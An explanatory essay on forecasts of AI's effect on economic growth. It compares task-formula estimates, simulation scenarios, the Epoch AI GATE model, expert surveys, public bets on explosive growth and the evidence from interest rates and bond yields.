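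For things people buy, the shrinking share in GDP is mostly correct. The thousandth hour of computing is worth less to its buyer than the first, and GDP counts it at that lower value. At an elasticity of 0.5, with everything else unchanged, unlimited free computing would have raised output in 2000 by only 4.5%. But GDP misses the benefit when something entirely new first appears, because there is no earlier price to compare it with.

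### What would have to double

Physical output, real GDP and welfare can therefore grow at very different rates. Physical output counts things such as houses, tonnes of steel or computing power, and the capacity to run AI already more than doubles each year. Real GDP weights each thing's growth by its share of spending. Welfare is how well off people are, which also depends on their health, their leisure and what they get for free. If AI let everyone work half as many hours for the same pay and output, GDP would stay level while most people's lives improved.

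A claim that the economy will double normally refers to real GDP. It doesn't mean that the economy will produce twice as much of everything or that people will be twice as well off. If the claim isn't adjusted for price changes, it may mean very little. The IMF expects world prices to rise 4.7% in 2026 and real output to grow 3.1%. If both rates continued, the value of world output at current prices would double in about nine years without any boost from AI. That is less than the ten years Elon Musk gave for AI and robots to double the global economy.

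## Forecasts, bets and market prices

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates published between 2023 and 2025. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points a year. The highest is 30 points, from GATE, a computer model of AI and the world economy that Epoch AI released in 2025. The list mixes estimates for TFP, output per worker and GDP, and the two highest, 18 and 30, are total growth rates rather than additions to normal growth.

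*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates three paths for the US economy up to 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of what economists, AI experts and others expect. The table converts the main estimates into growth of total real GDP. Where a source gives only the gain from AI, the table adds that gain to 2% growth, first multiplying it by Solow's 1.5 if it is a gain in TFP rather than in output per worker.

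| Estimate | Method and period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Task formula, US, ten-year average | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Modest scenario | Simulation, US, year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Economists, median | Survey, US, average for 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| OECD, 2025 | Task-level gains added up by industry, US and UK, ten-year average | 2.4–3.3% | 21–29 years |
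| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Task formula, ten-year average | 3.0% | 23 years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Share of work AI could automate, US, ten-year average | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | Survey, US, average for 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | Survey, US, average for 2045–2049 | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Substantial scenario | Simulation, US, year to January 2030 | 5.4% | 13 years |
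| GATE, slowed by three obstacles | Simulation, world, when AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Extreme scenario | Simulation, US, year to January 2030 | 15.4% | 4.5 years |
| GATE, default settings | Simulation, world, 2027 | 23% | 3.3 years |

The scenario figures are continuous rates, so a rate of 15.4% means output rises 16.6% in a year. They also describe a single year, whereas most of the lower estimates are averages over five or ten years. An economy could match Goldman Sachs's average over a decade and still have one or two years of much faster growth.

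### One formula, two answers

Several of the low estimates use a formula that Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024. It rests on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. If a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of spending. For AI this gives

TFP gain = exposed share × adopted share × labour saving × labour's share of cost.

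The exposed share is the part of GDP from tasks that AI could help with, and the adopted share is the fraction of those tasks where using AI is profitable. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
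| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Adopted share of exposed tasks | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The tenfold gap arises because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for each of the four inputs, and the differences multiply. The two largest differences are in how much work AI can help with and how much of that work firms will hand over to it.

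Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of where computer vision would be cheaper than paying people to inspect things. That is weak evidence about language models, which a firm can often use without building anything. He thinks his own result may still be too high, because the early studies of AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%. Aghion and Bunel cite a study in which workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three. They also checked their estimate against earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the effect of computers in the United States around 2000.

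Newer data support the higher inputs. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of paid work, and that people used it for a tenth of that work and cut the cost of that tenth by roughly a third. Putting these figures into the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3% so far, nearly half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The gain is still too small to see in the national accounts.

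The formula includes only savings on tasks that people already do. It leaves out new products, faster research and machines that build more machines, which are the main reasons people expect growth of 10% or more. It is a reasonable way to estimate growth over the next few years, but a low estimate is not evidence against very fast growth later.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published Korinek and colleagues' paper in September 2026. Two of the five authors, Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, are Anthropic economists, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek also lists the University of Virginia among his affiliations in *Transformative AI* (2026), a talk at the Bank of England. His earlier work with Trammell and with Suh supplied much of the theory of very fast growth. Anthropic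 sells the technology whose effects the paper estimates, but the paper states all its assumptions and attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All paid work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
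| AI work that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so tasks that improve slowly hold back growth. It calculates TFP gains with much the same formula as Acemoglu's, but with larger inputs. In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13% but GDP rises by 32%, because automated work needs computers and the country's capital grows by 56%. That growth in capital depends on an assumption about how readily investors respond to higher returns. If they responded a third as strongly, GDP would rise by 21%, and if they supplied any amount of capital at the current return, it would rise by 43%.

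Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page about the model, describes the extreme scenario as an economy that doubles every 4.5 years. That would happen if growth stayed at 15.4%, but the simulation reaches that rate only in its last year. From mid-2026 to January 2030, GDP rises by 40%, or about 10% a year on average, and nearly all the effect of AI comes after 2027. Growth is fast because the share of paid work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, and the share can't keep rising that quickly for long.

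The model also has no robots. AI can take over management, professional, sales and office work, but not building, nursing care or driving. The work AI can take over earns about 37% of income in the model. If all of it became free, output would rise by 60%, or roughly double if all the displaced workers moved into other jobs. By 2030 the extreme scenario is already a third of the way to a doubling, so growth of 15.4% could last only about three more years without robots or a much larger stock of ordinary capital. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave robots out.

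They also find that AI adds little through research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been, since research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. They call this a likely lower bound, because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation that produces explosive growth in other models. Among the economists who read a draft, including Acemoglu and Moll, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

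### GATE

The Epoch AI model reaches far higher rates because investment can multiply the number of AI workers. Spending on chips, along with better chips and algorithms, increases the computing power available for training and running AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the AI workers add to output, which pays for more chips. In the model, a single planner sets world investment at the level that makes people best off over their lifetimes.

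On the model's default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. It invests this much because, after full automation, AI would earn much of what the world's workers are now paid, roughly $50 trillion a year. Karger and colleagues quote an Epoch AI estimate that five of the largest US technology companies spent $448 billion on capital projects of all kinds in 2025, less than a fiftieth of the planner's figure. Epoch AI's researchers themselves consider the model's growth rate of 23% for 2027 extremely unlikely. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who led the work, as saying he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

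Epoch AI then added three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and passes 30% around full automation. This is the most useful result from GATE because it does not depend on the planner's implausible first-year investment. The model still leaves out the slow spread of technology through firms and the difficulty of building robots. It also leaves out TFP growth and self-improving software, which would make growth faster.

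Epoch AI concludes that no one is justified in being highly confident that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't. That seems right, as far as models can settle the question. But the model's planner would invest vastly more than companies do. Either investors are missing an extraordinary opportunity or the model makes automation look much cheaper and more certain than it is, and we can't tell which from the model alone.

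### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants were paid and took about eight hours on average. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (about 3%) finished, so the sample may not represent the profession even after the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

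In every group, the median forecast for growth in 2025 to 2029 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year. That is about half a percentage point above the usual official forecasts and would double the economy in about 28 years. The participants expected AI to keep improving. On average, economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory.

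Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Superforecasters expect 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI experts 5.3%. At 3.5%, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than at the 2.5% that economists expect overall. Participants are far less sure about the rapid-progress case, and the median economist's range for the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%.

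These answers look odd beside the growth models, since machines in the rapid scenario can do almost all work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists mostly cited the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power stations and data centres, ageing populations and trade wars. Some also expected lower GDP if many people left the workforce. This last reason is weak, since output would not fall if people left because machines did their jobs more cheaply.

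A better defence is that the scenario counted AI as able to do a task only if it did so as cheaply and reliably as a person does today. A robot that costs the same as a worker is only just worth buying, and such robots add little to growth in Trammell and Korinek's model. But prices would probably keep falling after 2030, and growth in the late 2040s would depend on how far they fell. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may also have nudged people towards ordinary growth rates, because its forms displayed past growth prominently.

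Survey forecasts of growth can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They put each person's answers into their model, which gave growth of 5.3% in 2030 for the median respondent. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for the growth rate itself, the answer was 2.4%. The samples and dates differ, and the 5.3% is for a single year. Still, many people seem to hold beliefs about AI that, if the model is right, imply faster growth than they would predict when asked directly.

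### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues split the spread in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 into its causes. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome. Another 16% came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow for a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each level of AI was. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

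The economists did differ about the arrival of capable AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If an event with probability *p* changes growth by *D* points, uncertainty about the event contributes

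*p*(1 − *p*)*D*²

to the variance, a measure of spread. With *p* at 0.14 and *D* at 1, this is 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.2, which matches what Karger and colleagues found for the gap between scenarios. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add 13 points, as in the extreme scenario, the same term would be 20, and whether rapid AI arrives would explain most of the spread.

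The result therefore holds for people who expect AI to change growth only modestly, and it shows that better evidence about AI's abilities would not make them agree. It is weaker evidence about the disagreement between these economists and people who expect growth of 15% or more. Karger and colleagues add that two people may have pictured different machines under the same scenario, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about economics would really be about AI.

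### A bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people made in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, staked $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side. On the other side, the economist Benjamin Moll, who with Imas listed five assumptions behind double-digit growth, staked $40,000, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

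The totals are $60,000 against $240,000, so each side breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. The bet favours the first side if the chance is higher and the second if it is lower. The odds show only that the two sides put the chance on either side of roughly 20%, not what the five believe beyond that. Because money would be worth less to the winners if everyone were suddenly much richer, the first side probably needs a chance somewhat above 20% to find the bet attractive. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

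Growth counts only from the highest output per person reached at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a slump cannot decide the bet. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.

MacAskill's side would lose the bet even if output per person grew by 14% every year from 2027 to 2033, which would make Americans two and a half times as rich. The extreme scenario would meet the bet's threshold, since its 15.4% continuous growth is about 16.3% a year per person. The substantial scenario would miss it by about ten percentage points.

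People have made similar bets before, with a higher threshold and a later deadline. *Explosive Growth Bet*, on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. Caplan offers to bet against Barnett too. These bets are weak evidence of what people in general believe, because a handful of volunteers set the odds.

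### The interest-rate argument

Financial markets combine the views of far more people, with far more money at stake. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon would push up long-term interest rates. Because rates were low, they wrote, either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

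Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the reasoning in full. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more, so the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) rises. The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

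Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at one, consumption growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, close to the rate in rich countries, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Estimates of *σ* run from about 0.2 to 2, and even with *σ* at 2, growth of 30% would give a rate of 16%. The 40% return in Korinek and Suh's automated economy follows from the same rule. A fear that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, because people who expect to die have less reason to save.

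Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using yields on inflation-linked government bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts, and none of the periods includes annual growth near 30%.

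The rule assumes that everyone is certain about growth. If they aren't, interest rates respond much less. For example, consumption might grow 1% a year for 20 years and then have a one in five chance of growing 30% a year for the next ten. A 30-year bond would then yield 2.7% a year after inflation, compared with 2% if there were no chance of a boom and 11.7% if the boom were certain. The yield rises so little because buyers care most about having money if the boom doesn't happen, which is more likely and would leave them much poorer. In a boom, an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. A chance *p* of a very large boom adds at most about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the yearly yield of a bond lasting *T* years. Over 30 years, a 20% chance adds at most 0.7 percentage points and a 50% chance at most 2.3.

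The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds was about 1.5% when Chow and colleagues wrote their post, and about 2.5% in 2025. Higher Federal Reserve interest rates and heavy government borrowing could explain the whole rise. Even if AI explained all of it, the formula would put the chance of a very large boom within 30 years at about 26%. If investors thought explosive growth was near and almost certain, yields would probably be higher. But yields at this level don't show whether investors give it a one in five chance or no chance at all.

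Another objection is that nobody can make money by correcting the market. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the forum post, argues that a bet on transformative AI ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or so rich that more money makes no difference. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) According to the reply, the sensible response is to spend more today, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. This argument is less convincing if the boom is some way off, because an investor who bet against long-term bonds would profit as soon as other investors also came to expect the boom, possibly years before it happened.

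The link can also fail if growth does not make an extra dollar less valuable. AI might bring so many new products that people always want more money, or people might care mainly about how their spending compares with their neighbours'. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates need not rise in either case. Investors may also respond to uncertainty by saving more. The asset manager PIMCO expects in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI could lower real rates for some years because worried people want safe assets, even if it raises growth later. In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, reported in Robeco's investor newsletter *Divergent*, nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

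Andrews and Farboodi looked at how bond yields moved when companies released major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell, including those on inflation-linked bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign of faster growth. In a simple model of saving, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The releases might also have lowered yields by making people worry about their jobs and save more.

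Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. In the simplest model, the two effects cancel when *σ* is one, so a share is worth the same multiple of its dividend whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%. The rise in the value of AI companies therefore suggests that investors expect those companies to earn a great deal, but we can't infer from it how fast they expect the whole economy to grow.
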